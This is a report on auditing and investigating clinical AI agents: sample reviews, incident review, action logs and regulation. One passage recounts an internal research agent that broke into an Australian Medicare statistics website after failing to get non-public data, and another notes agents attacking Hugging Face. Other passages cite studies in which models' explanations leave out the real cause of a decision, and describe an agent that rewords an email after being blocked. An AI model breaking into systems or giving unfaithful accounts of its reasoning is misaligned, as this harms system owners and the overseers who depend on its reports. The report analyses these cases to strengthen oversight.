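A required agreement rate is a stricter test. Legion's 98% rule allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. If every disagreement were an agent error, an agent with a 1% error rate would pass 89% of the time, and one with a 3% rate would pass 13% of the time. The second test, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, would almost always stop the 3% agent. It would also stop the 1% agent more than half the time, so differences in physicians' judgement could hold back a good system. Doctronic's agreement includes physician agreement as a benchmark but doesn't set a required rate.

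A fast agent also moves quickly through stages measured in cases. The hypothetical renewal agent would issue 250 renewals in less than two days and the next 1,000 within a week. If harm takes six weeks to lead to a hospital admission, review would already have dropped to monthly samples before the first patient was admitted. Doctronic has avoided this problem so far because it started slowly, but a popular service could run into it. Requiring a minimum time in each stage, as well as a minimum number of cases, would fix this.

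The value of the second stage depends on how soon physicians read the cases. The agreement doesn't set a deadline, although the state promised in its reply to the board that review would happen "soon after" the prescription. If patients collect their medicine after two days, a physician who reads each renewal the next morning can still cancel a wrong one. With a weekly review, patients would already have collected about 30 of the 42 wrong renewals that the faulty agent makes in a week.

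### What a monthly sample can show

Once the agent moves to monthly samples, most renewals go unread. A small service with 1,000 renewals a month and a 10% sample would review 100. If 0.5% of its renewals were wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a month would be

> 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39%.

In the other 61% of months, the sample would show no errors, although the service had made about five wrong renewals. The sample would need to include about 600 renewals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

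The hypothetical renewal agent handles 6,000 requests in a 30-day month, so a 10% sample contains 600. At the normal error rate of 1%, clinicians would expect to find six errors in the sample. If a fault raises the rate to 3% from the first day of the month, they would expect 18. An alarm set at 12 errors would catch this fault about 95% of the time and give a false alarm about once every four years. By the end of the month, however, the agent would have made 120 extra wrong renewals. Taking four more days to decide and one to stop the agent would bring the total to 140.

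A fault that starts mid-month is worse, because the sample would contain about 12 errors and the alarm would have only about an even chance of going off. If it didn't go off, the fault would continue until the next review, 45 days after it began, and add 180 wrong renewals.

The monthly schedule causes much of this delay. The same clinicians could read 20 requests a day instead of 600 at the end of the month, and enter each result in a cumulative-sum chart. They would do no more work, and the alarm would come after about 15 days and 60 extra wrong renewals.

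Doctronic's agreement also allows samples as small as 5%. The clinics would then expect to find three errors in a normal month and nine in a month with the fault. An alarm set at seven errors would catch the fault about four times in five, with a false alarm every two or three years.

Reviewing a sample lets staff estimate the error rate, but leaves most of the affected patients unidentified. In the month of the fault, the agent makes 180 wrong renewals, and a reviewer who catches every error in the 10% sample finds 18. To find the other 162, staff would have to read about 3,900 more renewals, which would take 130 hours at two minutes each. The clinics should plan for this work before the agent starts, because by the time the search is needed, the patients are already taking the medicine.

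### Choosing which cases to read

The clinics can find more errors with the same 600 reviews if they read more of the risky cases. Each month, the agent handles 1,200 complicated requests and 4,800 simple ones. If it gets 4% of the complicated requests and 0.25% of the simple ones wrong, it makes 48 + 12 = 60 errors, the usual 1% error rate.

In a simple random sample of 600 requests, clinicians would read 120 complicated requests and 480 simple ones, and would find about six errors. If they instead read 400 complicated requests and 200 simple ones, they would find 16 errors in the first group and, on average, half an error in the second, which would give them nearly three times as many errors to learn from.

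However, 16.5 errors in 600 reviews looks like an error rate of 2.75%, because the sample contains too many complicated requests. Inverse weighting, which counts each error as one divided by its chance of review, corrects this:

> 16 × (1,200 / 400) + 0.5 × (4,800 / 200) = 48 + 12 = 60 errors, or 1%.

Each error found in a simple request counts as 24, so finding one more by chance raises the month's estimate from 48 to 72. A useful rule for getting the most precise total is to allocate reviews to each group in proportion to its size times the square root of its error rate, which here means 300 reviews per group.

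Targeting also depends on the clinics knowing where the risk is. If the fault added its four daily errors only to simple requests, clinicians who read only complicated ones would never find it. If the sample included 200 simple requests, they would find five or six errors instead of the usual one or none.

Doctronic's agreement offers other ways to choose cases. It describes a language model that checks every patient interaction, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a physician. Clinicians could read every case the model flags, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors it misses. For example, if a month's 6,000 requests contain 60 errors and the model flags 300 requests containing 30 of them, clinicians would find those 30. A random 300 of the other 5,700 would contain about 1.6 errors on average. Each sampled request represents 19, so clinicians would estimate,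 on average, that the model had missed 30 errors.

### How often reviewers miss an error

All these calculations assume that a clinician who reads a wrong renewal notices the mistake, but experiments suggest that this is optimistic. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

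Doctors may take more care with real patients than with a simulated inbox. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, while only about one in 70 of the renewal agent's renewals is normally wrong. A reviewer who has just approved 60 correct renewals has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

Reviewers can miss more errors when a heavy workload forces them to work faster. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five radiologists to read abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and then about twice as fast. The radiologists made a major miss in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed. The study was small and did not involve AI, but it suggests that review could get worse if an agent takes more actions while the number of reviewers stays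 the same.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, is a separate problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

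If reviewers catch only one error in three, as in the inbox experiment, the monthly sample of 600 reviews would reveal two errors in a normal month and six in a faulty one. An alarm set at six errors would go off in only a little over half of faulty months. A low catch rate also weakens review before action, since the physician would miss four of the faulty agent's six daily errors.

The clinics can measure the catch rate by planting errors. They might add one wrong renewal a day to the review list, for a fictitious patient so that no pharmacy receives it. If reviewers catch 18 of 30 planted errors in a month, their catch rate is about 60%, and finding 12 real errors would suggest that the sample contained about 20. With 30 planted cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 78%, so several months' results would give a better estimate. The planted errors also need to be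 as subtle as real ones, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

Another remedy is to hide the agent's decision until the reviewer has made one. The reviewer then has to decide whether to renew the prescription instead of whether to object. This takes longer but removes the suggestion that causes automation bias. For a sample of 20 requests a day, the extra time is manageable. Reviewers should also be able to open the patient's full record, or they will repeat any mistake that comes from missing information.

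### Auditing X-rays that only software has read

Reviewing a sample of cases matters most when nobody would otherwise see them, as with chest X-rays that software reports as normal on its own. A missed tumour may not be discovered until the patient returns with symptoms, but the department can estimate the error rate sooner by having a radiologist read a random sample of these scans.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues retrospectively tested a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The tool marked 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal scans as abnormal, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It also cleared 120 of the 429 normal scans, and could have reported those 120 without a radiologist.

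The tool's sensitivity is impressive, but 10 of the 130 scans it would have released as normal were abnormal. An audit would measure this error rate, 7.7%, which is high mainly because 72% of the patients had an abnormal scan. If only 10% did, the same tool would release about 253 of every 1,000 scans, and about one of those would be abnormal, a rate of 0.36%. A department therefore can't take its expected error rate from another hospital's study unless the patients are similar.

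If 0.36% of scans were abnormal, an audit of 100 would have about a 30% chance of including at least one abnormal scan. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a department would need to audit about 300 scans in a row without finding an error. It could audit every released scan in the first weeks and a smaller share later, as the Utah pilots plan to do with prescriptions.

The auditing radiologist also needs to work blind. Automation bias is likely if the scans arrive in a folder marked as normal, so the department should mix them, unlabeled, into the ordinary reading list. One reading may still not be enough. In the Danish study, the hospitals' original reports identified only about 72% of the abnormal scans, although some radiologists may have left out findings they considered unimportant. The sample is small enough for the department to use two independent readers,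 with a third to settle disagreements.

When the audit finds a missed abnormality, the department can re-read other stored scans from the same machine, software version and period. This is easier than tracing the renewal agent's errors, because a scan contains most of the evidence. A renewal record contains only what the agent asked and retrieved, so a reviewer who suspects that the agent missed a new pregnancy may have to phone the patient.

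## Incident review after harm

An incident review starts with a patient who was harmed, or nearly harmed, and works back to the causes so that the hospital can prevent a repeat. This differs from a sampled audit, which looks for errors among the agent's decisions. Hospitals reviewed incidents long before they used AI, and some will probably first learn of a faulty agent from such a review.

### From the report to the repair

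Suppose the renewal agent renews a 71-year-old woman's blood-pressure drug when it should have referred her to a clinician, and six weeks later she goes into hospital with kidney damage. A pharmacist who suspects the drug caused the damage files a report, usually on a short electronic form. Staff make the patient safe and save any evidence that might be lost, including the agent's logs.

A patient-safety team then triages the report, rating how serious the harm was and how likely it is to happen again, and decides whether to investigate. If it does, investigators interview the people involved, in this case the patient, the pharmacist, the ward staff and the vendor's engineers. They preferably do this within days, before memories fade. From the interviews and records, they write a timeline and mark where events departed from what should have happened.

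In root cause analysis, the review team asks why each departure happened, and keeps asking why until it reaches something the organisation can change. The woman kept taking the drug because the agent renewed it. The agent renewed it because her kidney result arrived blank, and the agent treats a blank as normal. The result was blank because the laboratory had changed its file format, and the clinics didn't know about the change because nobody there was responsible for asking. The "root" could be the software, the laboratory or the clinics' management, depending on where the team stops. England's National Health Service has moved away from the term largely for this reason, and its current framework has investigators examine how several factors combined.

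The last step is corrective action, with a named person responsible and a later check that it worked. *RCA²* (2015), guidance from the US National Patient Safety Foundation, ranks such actions by strength. Changing the agent so that it can't renew when a result is blank is a strong action, while training staff or writing a new policy is weak because it relies on people remembering.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, expects the analysis and action plan within 45 working days of the hospital learning of a death or severe harm of this kind. England used to allow 60 working days. Under its newer Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, most reviews should take one to three months, and none more than six. If the software counts as a medical device, US hospitals must also report a death to the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or a serious injury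 to the manufacturer, within 10 working days.

These periods are reasonable for a surgical error that happened once. The renewal agent, however, makes four extra wrong renewals every day, so it has made 168 by the time the woman reaches hospital on day 42. Waiting another 45 business days, or about 63 calendar days, to stop it would add 252 more. The rules don't require the clinics to wait that long. If the triage team suspends the agent three days after she reaches hospital, the total will be 180. The clinics should therefore decide at triage whether to stop the agent, and leave only the permanent repair until the end of the review.

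### Harm that hospitals don't record

The review process can't start until somebody recognises the harm and reports it. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), tested how often this happens. Investigators found harm in the records of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, then checked whether the hospitals' own systems had captured it.

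Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the investigators found 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of the events. Their surveillance systems had captured 35% of these and missed 49%, and the other 16% were unclear. The headline's "more than half" is correct only if the systems also missed some of the unclear events. The systems were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. Staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm.

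Among the 48 captured events with enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. If those 48 are typical of captured events, 100 harm events lead to about 35 definite records, 12 investigations and eight improvements.

Hospitals often declined to investigate because they considered the harm unpreventable or a known side effect. Kidney damage in an older patient on a blood-pressure drug fits that description, so the woman's doctors could treat her well without asking who had renewed the prescription.

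Regulators learn of even fewer cases. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but they reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79.

Suppose one in 20 of the renewal agent's wrong renewals puts a patient in hospital, and hospitals investigate one harm event in eight. One wrong renewal in 160 then leads to an investigation. At four extra wrong renewals a day, the fault would prompt one investigation every 40 days on average. Because the harm takes six weeks to appear, the first investigation would open around day 82, after 328 extra wrong renewals. The cumulative-sum chart would detect the fault in about 15 days, after about 60 extra wrong renewals.

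Even this may be optimistic, because the US figures cover harm to hospital inpatients, which happened with staff present. The woman's harm began with an online renewal at home, and the hospital treating her might not know that software issued it. Smaller errors are even less likely to be reported. If an agent sends thousands of messages to the wrong clinic and each patient waits an extra four days, hardly anyone will file a report, even though the total delay is very large.

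Near misses can show up much sooner. If pharmacists query one wrong renewal in 20 before the patient collects the medicine, the fault would produce an extra query about every five days. The clinics will miss this warning if a clinician just corrects the prescription when a pharmacist phones and nobody files the query as an incident report.

### Linking the harm to the software

Reports about AI devices often don't contain enough information to tell whether the AI was involved. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI and that 148 (34%) contained too little information to decide.

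*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) examined 266 safety events that companies, hospitals and others reported to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of them, so the blank kidney result was a fairly typical fault. Only 7% of the events came from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. Neither study covered language-model agents, and because reporting was voluntary or incomplete, the numbers can't be used to estimate how often any device fails.

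Even when investigators establish that the agent caused the harm, one case is weak evidence that its error rate has changed. The renewal agent makes two wrong renewals a day even when working normally. Suppose the clinics had put the chance of an active fault at 5% before they heard about the woman. A wrong renewal is three times as likely during the fault, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, or a probability of 14%, which wouldn't justify much on its own.

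Investigators who know the mechanism of a harm can act without estimating how often it occurs. Once they find that the patient's result arrived blank after a change in file format, they know that other patients of the same laboratory are at risk. This is the strongest argument for incident review, because a monitor can detect that referrals have fallen by four a day, but people have to find out that the laboratory had nobody to notify about its new format.

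### An uninvited note-taker in Ontario

Two documented incidents show what investigations can find and how long they can take, though neither involved a clinical decision agent. In the first, a note-taking tool recorded a meeting, and in the second, a research agent broke into a health statistics website.

On 23 September 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital discussed their liver patients in an online meeting. Otter.ai, a transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined the meeting and recorded it. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario describes the incident in its letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

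The tool belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, contrary to hospital policy, and the organiser had never removed him from the invitation. When he installed Otter.ai on his own device 15 months after leaving, it found the meeting in his calendar and, as Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, attended without him.

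An investigator could find those two gaps by asking how the tool got the link. No statistical monitor would have found them, because there was only one event, there was no baseline to compare it with, and the hospital didn't run the tool.

People noticed the breach quickly because Otter.ai emailed them a summary and access to the transcript, but the hospital didn't notify the regulator and five of the seven affected patients until 17 December, 85 days after the meeting (the other two had died). Of the 65 people the email was addressed to, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the remaining 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but the physician didn't respond. The regulator wrote on 27 October 2025 that the hospital should have asked the company directly. Thirteen months after the meeting,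 the hospital still had no confirmation that the company had deleted the patients' names, diagnoses and treatment details.

The regulator's recommendations were also stronger than the hospital's own corrective actions. The hospital blocked AI transcription tools on its premises and added AI to its privacy training. These steps would probably not have prevented this incident, because the tool got in through the personal calendar of a former employee who had left two years before the new training began. The regulator addressed that route by recommending an audit of how the hospital removes people's access when they leave, and a virtual lobby where the host must admit each participant. With a lobby, the host would have seen an unfamiliar name before anyone mentioned a patient.

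### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After it failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

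Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the break-in to 18 June. Documents later released to parliament put it at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on those documents.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in until OpenAI had recorded it internally | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
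| OpenAI's internal record until its email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Email until government staff read it | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days |
| Staff reading it until the portal went offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the responsible agency, Services Australia, rated the impact as low. The delays would have mattered much more if the portal had held prescriptions.

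Detection took the longest and depended partly on luck. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI responded by searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". During that search, it found the Medicare break-in, which nobody seems to have noticed when it happened.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI eventually wrote to a public mailbox that staff checked only once a day. The mailbox attracted criticism, but it accounted for only a day and a half of the delay. If a vendor knew about the fault in the renewal agent and took 29 days to tell the clinics, patients would receive another 116 wrong prescriptions.

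### What investigators need in the record

OpenAI could look for June's incident in August because it had kept its agents' records. For a clinical agent, investigators need an action record, which is the stored sequence of the agent's inputs, tool calls, decisions and effects, with versions and times. In the woman's case, each part answers a different question:

| What to store | What it would settle |
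|---|---|
| Patient data exactly as the agent received them | Was her kidney result blank, old or normal? |
| Versions of the model, prompt and settings | Had anything changed shortly before the renewal? |
| Text the agent retrieved, with its edition | Did the agent use an outdated dosing guideline? |
| Tool calls, with their inputs, results and failures | Did the agent request the result, and what came back? |
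| Permissions | Was the agent allowed to renew this drug? |
| Approvals | Did a clinician approve the renewal, and on what information? |
| Times of each step | Did the result arrive before or after the renewal? |

A link to the patient's current chart can't replace the first item. By the time the investigation opens, the laboratory may have sent the missing result again, which would make it look as if the agent had ignored it.

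The clinics also have to keep the record long enough for the harm to appear. The monitoring platform in the British X-ray study deleted its raw data after 30 days. That setting would delete the renewal agent's record of the woman's case 12 days before she reached hospital. Some laws set minimum periods for keeping logs, but the clinics should also consider how long each kind of harm takes to appear.

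*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a large log may still be useless. It considers rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". For each rule, an auditor can find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. If every relevant entry lacks a field that the rule depends on, the record is insufficient however many entries it has.

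Suppose the renewal agent must have a kidney result less than 12 months old for each renewal. If its record contains the result but not the date of the blood test, nobody can check whether any of its 144 daily renewals followed the rule. Adding one field for the date would make this possible, but only for future renewals.

Investigators also need a record of blocked and failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, changes the wording and gets approval on the second attempt. If the record contains only the final email, the message looks routine. Similarly, a renewal agent might query the prescription database, get an error and continue with old data. Investigators would not see this unless the record included the failed query.

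Reviewers also need to trust the record, particularly when the vendor that stores it may be at fault. One protection is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A digital signature also lets outsiders check the record without relying on the vendor's system. Neither protects against a vendor that never records a step.

### The cost of logging and the limits of recovery

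Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, a system that intercepts each tool call, checks it against a set of rules and writes a signed, chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. If the renewal agent makes ten tool calls per request, the delay adds up to about 17 seconds over a day of 200 requests. The measurement doesn't include the cost of storing clinical data securely, which may well be a bigger burden than the delay.

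A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues treat this as a sign that most projects aren't ready for audits, since a tool that accepts unchecked input can't produce reliable records. The evidence is indirect, because the scan didn't test whether anyone could reconstruct what the agents had done.

The third experiment tested what auditors can recover when the logs are missing. Its method hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so an auditor with the right key can tell which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. In a harsher test that removed all the agents' identifiers, it attributed 22% to 24% correctly, compared with 0% to 4% for the alternatives.

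This could help when several agents have written parts of a discharge summary and nobody recorded which agent wrote what. It can't show which blood result an agent read or whether the agent was allowed to act, and it has to be set up before the agents write the text. Clinics that rent a model would also need the provider's help to add the signal. The renewal agent still needs a proper record.

### Rebuilding a decision and running it again

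Investigators can use an action record to establish what information the agent had and which rules applied when it made the decision. They can also use it to rerun the agent on the same inputs and see what it does.

Rebuilding is the more dependable of the two because it doesn't involve the model. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for insurance and similar work that reconstructs a case from a log that software can only add to. For each decision, the log records every fact used, its value at the time and the version of the rule. In one example, an agent approves a $4,800 claim under a $5,000 limit, and a new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. An auditor can see from the log that the approval was valid when the agent gave it but invalid by the time of payment.

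Bhadane and colleagues also warn against letting a summary replace the facts. In another example, an agent reduces three separate problems with a property to "one material issue". If the log kept only that phrase, nobody could later discover the error. A renewal agent's note that "blood tests are fine" would cause the same problem unless the record also held the blank result. The design was tested on only 42 scripted cases, none of them clinical, and some of the researchers work for a company in this field. The test illustrates the design's logic but provides little evidence of how the system would perform in a hospital.

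Investigators may be unable to rerun the version of the agent that acted, because the provider may have withdrawn it or silently replaced it under the same name. If the record doesn't identify the version, they may not know that they are testing a different model.

Reruns can also miss a rare error by chance. Suppose the agent overlooks an abnormal result in one run out of 50. If investigators run the woman's case ten times, they have only an 18% chance of seeing the error (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and they might wrongly conclude that the agent works. They would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance. The action record is enough to establish that the error happened, and the reruns help estimate how often it would happen again.

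### Why a written explanation may leave out the cause

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence for an investigator, as it is for a monitor, because nothing ensures that it matches the computation behind the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations gave plausible reasons without mentioning the pattern.

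The renewal agent might similarly write that it renewed the drug because the woman's blood pressure was stable. That could be true and still leave out that her kidney result was blank, and that the agent would have referred her if the result had been there. Investigators can test for this by restoring the missing result, rerunning the case several times and seeing whether the decision changes.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that works up emergency patients. At each step, the system asks a model a question, and the model gives a probability for every option on a list, such as ordering a chest scan or settling on a diagnosis, rather than writing out a decision. Fixed rules then turn the probabilities into actions. The system stores each question, the patient data used to answer it, the probabilities and the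 rule, so a reviewer can see which alternatives were close and can go back to any step and ask the question again.

The team ran Decision2Care on the records of 546 past emergency admissions at a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It reached the recorded diagnosis in 86.5% of cases, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for a language-model agent tested with three different models. Decision2Care is easier to audit, but it was significantly less accurate than the agent with either of the two better models. It took a median of 2.2 seconds per patient, while the agent took more than 90. An investigator could therefore rerun a case 100 times in under four minutes, instead of more than two and a half hours.

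To find out which evidence the agent relied on, the researchers removed one source at a time and repeated the diagnosis. Doctors measure two enzymes, lipase and amylase, to diagnose pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas). Among 37 pancreatitis patients who had results for these enzymes, removing the results cut accuracy by 54 percentage points. Removing CT reports cut accuracy by 24 points among the patients who had them. Removing routine blood tests made almost no difference.

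If two inputs carry the same information, removing either one may not change what the agent does, even though it depends on having at least one of them. An investigator who removes inputs only one at a time could wrongly rule out both, so removing related inputs together is also worthwhile.

Decision2Care's confidence was high enough for it to keep 269 of the 546 cases instead of flagging them for a clinician, and four of those 269 diagnoses were wrong. The researchers found that, in each of the four, a single imaging report had raised the agent's confidence from below 0.5 to above 0.7. When they removed the report, the agent gave the correct diagnosis in three of the four cases.

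The fourth patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. An ultrasound report described the findings as compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent accepted that as the diagnosis without ordering a pancreatic enzyme test. Adding the patient's lipase result didn't change the agent's diagnosis, but it lowered the agent's confidence to 0.62, below the 0.70 limit, so a clinician would have reviewed the case. A hospital could, for example, require the enzyme test before the agent accepts a gallbladder diagnosis.

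The researchers examined only four cases, which they chose because the agent was confident. The other 67 errors in that run, which the agent flagged for review, might be harder to trace to one report. One of the four is also debatable, because the agent recorded bleeding seen on a scan taken the day after gallbladder surgery, while the hospital's records listed the gallbladder disease that had led to the operation. The study was retrospective, and nobody has yet tested whether real investigators reach better conclusions with such a record. The study does show that storing alternatives and rerunning decisions can produce answers that a written explanation might not.

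### From one patient to all the others

If the investigation ends with the woman's case, most of the affected patients will go untreated. By day 45, when the triage team suspends the agent, the fault has caused 180 extra wrong renewals, and most of the patients who received them feel well enough that they haven't contacted anyone.

Investigators can use the cause to find the affected requests. Kidney results have been arriving blank since the file format changed, so staff can search the action records for every request with a blank result since then. There are now six a day instead of the usual two, or 270 over 45 days. At two minutes each, a clinician can read them in nine hours. If the records didn't contain the data as the agent received them, staff would have to review all of the roughly 6,700 renewals from that period, which would take more than 220 hours.

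Staff should look for every patient exposed to the same cause of harm. If they looked only for patients with kidney damage, they would miss the larger number who are not yet ill and whom a phone call could still protect. They should get the original results from the laboratory, rank the patients by how abnormal those results are, and call those at greatest risk first.

A search can also be too narrow. The format change might have turned some results into zeros, which the search for blanks would miss. Staff can check this by comparing a random 300 of the remaining requests with the laboratory's originals. If none has an altered result, the clinics can be 95% confident that the problem affects fewer than about 1% of the rest. If one does, they need to widen the search.

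The fault may affect more than the agent's renewals. Potassium results from the laboratory might be blank too, and any other software that reads the laboratory's files could make the same mistake. The vendor's other customers probably also have an agent that treats a blank as normal, even if their laboratories haven't changed anything yet. The vendor can search all of its customers' records at once, as OpenAI did with its own after the Hugging Face incident. But those customers can protect their patients only if the vendor promptly tells them what it finds.

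## What governance documents can and cannot do

Hospitals, vendors and regulators produce many governance documents, including policies, approvals, model descriptions and monitoring plans. The terms agreed in them beforehand determine whether a vendor must warn its other customers about a fault, and whether anyone at those clinics must act on the warning. A document cannot detect a rise in the renewal agent's mistakes, but a good one can shorten the time between an alarm and the agent's suspension.

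### The main documents and who acts on them

A hospital's AI policy sets rules for all its AI tools, such as which ones staff may use and with what data. A committee then approves each tool separately. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the approval cover the intended use, eligible patients, prohibited uses, the data the tool depends on, a named clinical owner, the measures to monitor, how often to review them, how to report incidents and how to handle updates. The hospital should also keep its own record of the version in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds a rollback plan for returning to an earlier version.

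The committee relies partly on the vendor's model description, often called a model card. It summarises what the model is for, what data its developers used, how well it performed and where it is known to fail. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include US health systems and technology companies, publishes a template for model cards. The most useful part is probably the description of the test patients, because they may not resemble the patients the committee is responsible for.

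A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer alter an AI device without a new FDA application each time. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, their risks and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes once they pass the tests. A plan for the renewal agent might let the vendor lower referrals from 28% to 20% of requests if clinicians judge at least 990 of 1,000 test decisions correct. The plan couldn't cover a silent update, because the vendor can't describe a change it doesn't know about.

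The Joint Commission and CHAI issued voluntary guidance in September 2025 that covers policies, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. It leaves hospitals to choose their own measures and limits.

| Document | Who writes it | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital AI policy | Hospital management | Anyone who buys or uses AI tools |
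| Committee approval | The hospital's AI committee | The tool's clinical owner |
| Model description | The vendor | The committee, before it approves the tool |
| Predetermined change control plan | The manufacturer, with FDA authorisation | The manufacturer, before each change |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | The two organisations | Hospitals that choose to follow it |

Committees can also read too much into an FDA clearance. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that, of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025, researchers found only three with a study of outcomes such as death or readmission. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* warns that authorisation is not enough to show that a tool is safe or fair in a particular hospital.

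Some tools reach patients without federal clearance. Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis in one external study, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). Because Epic supplied the model as decision support, the hospitals' own governance was the only check on it before it was used on the wards.

### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, such as hospitals, who use it. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee and stop it, and so that it records events automatically. An agent that decides on treatment would normally be a medical device that needs outside certification, which makes it high-risk under the Act.

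Article 26, as Cognizant summarises it, requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The hospital must immediately inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident, and must suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to health.

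These duties have not started. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. For systems that triage emergency patients, which the Act lists separately, they start on 2 December 2027. Meanwhile, the EU's Medical Device Regulation gives manufacturers 15 days to report most serious incidents, or 10 if a patient dies.

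Six months of logs would be enough to investigate the case of the woman whose kidney damage appeared six weeks after her renewal, but they might not help a patient who returns with symptoms a year after software wrongly reported her chest X-ray as normal. The Act also sets no limit on how long a fault may run before the hospital notices. A clinic that reads a sample once a month and promptly reports what it finds could argue that it had complied, even if a fault had run for most of that month.

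### The FDA's position on software that acts alone

The FDA has no separate rule for clinical AI agents. Software that supports a health professional's decision can fall outside device regulation if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA kept this condition in its January 2026 guidance on decision support, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The renewal agent could hardly qualify for this exemption when it sends a prescription without a professional's review. Utah's agreements relax state rules, so they can't settle whether federal device regulation applies.

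The FDA does authorise autonomous devices, including insulin pumps that adjust doses and, in 2018, software that screens eye photographs for diabetic damage without a specialist's reading. But according to MedTech Dive, none of the more than 1,500 devices with an AI component that it had authorised by September 2026 used generative AI, the kind that includes language models. No generative device therefore has an authorised change control plan. One lawyer told the outlet that most generative tools on sale were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by keeping to administrative work.

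An FDA pilot called TEMPO also lets selected companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, ranks risk by how much harm a wrong output could do and how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing somebody to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The renewal agent would be at the third level while clinicians approve every renewal, and presumably at the fourth once they read only a sample.

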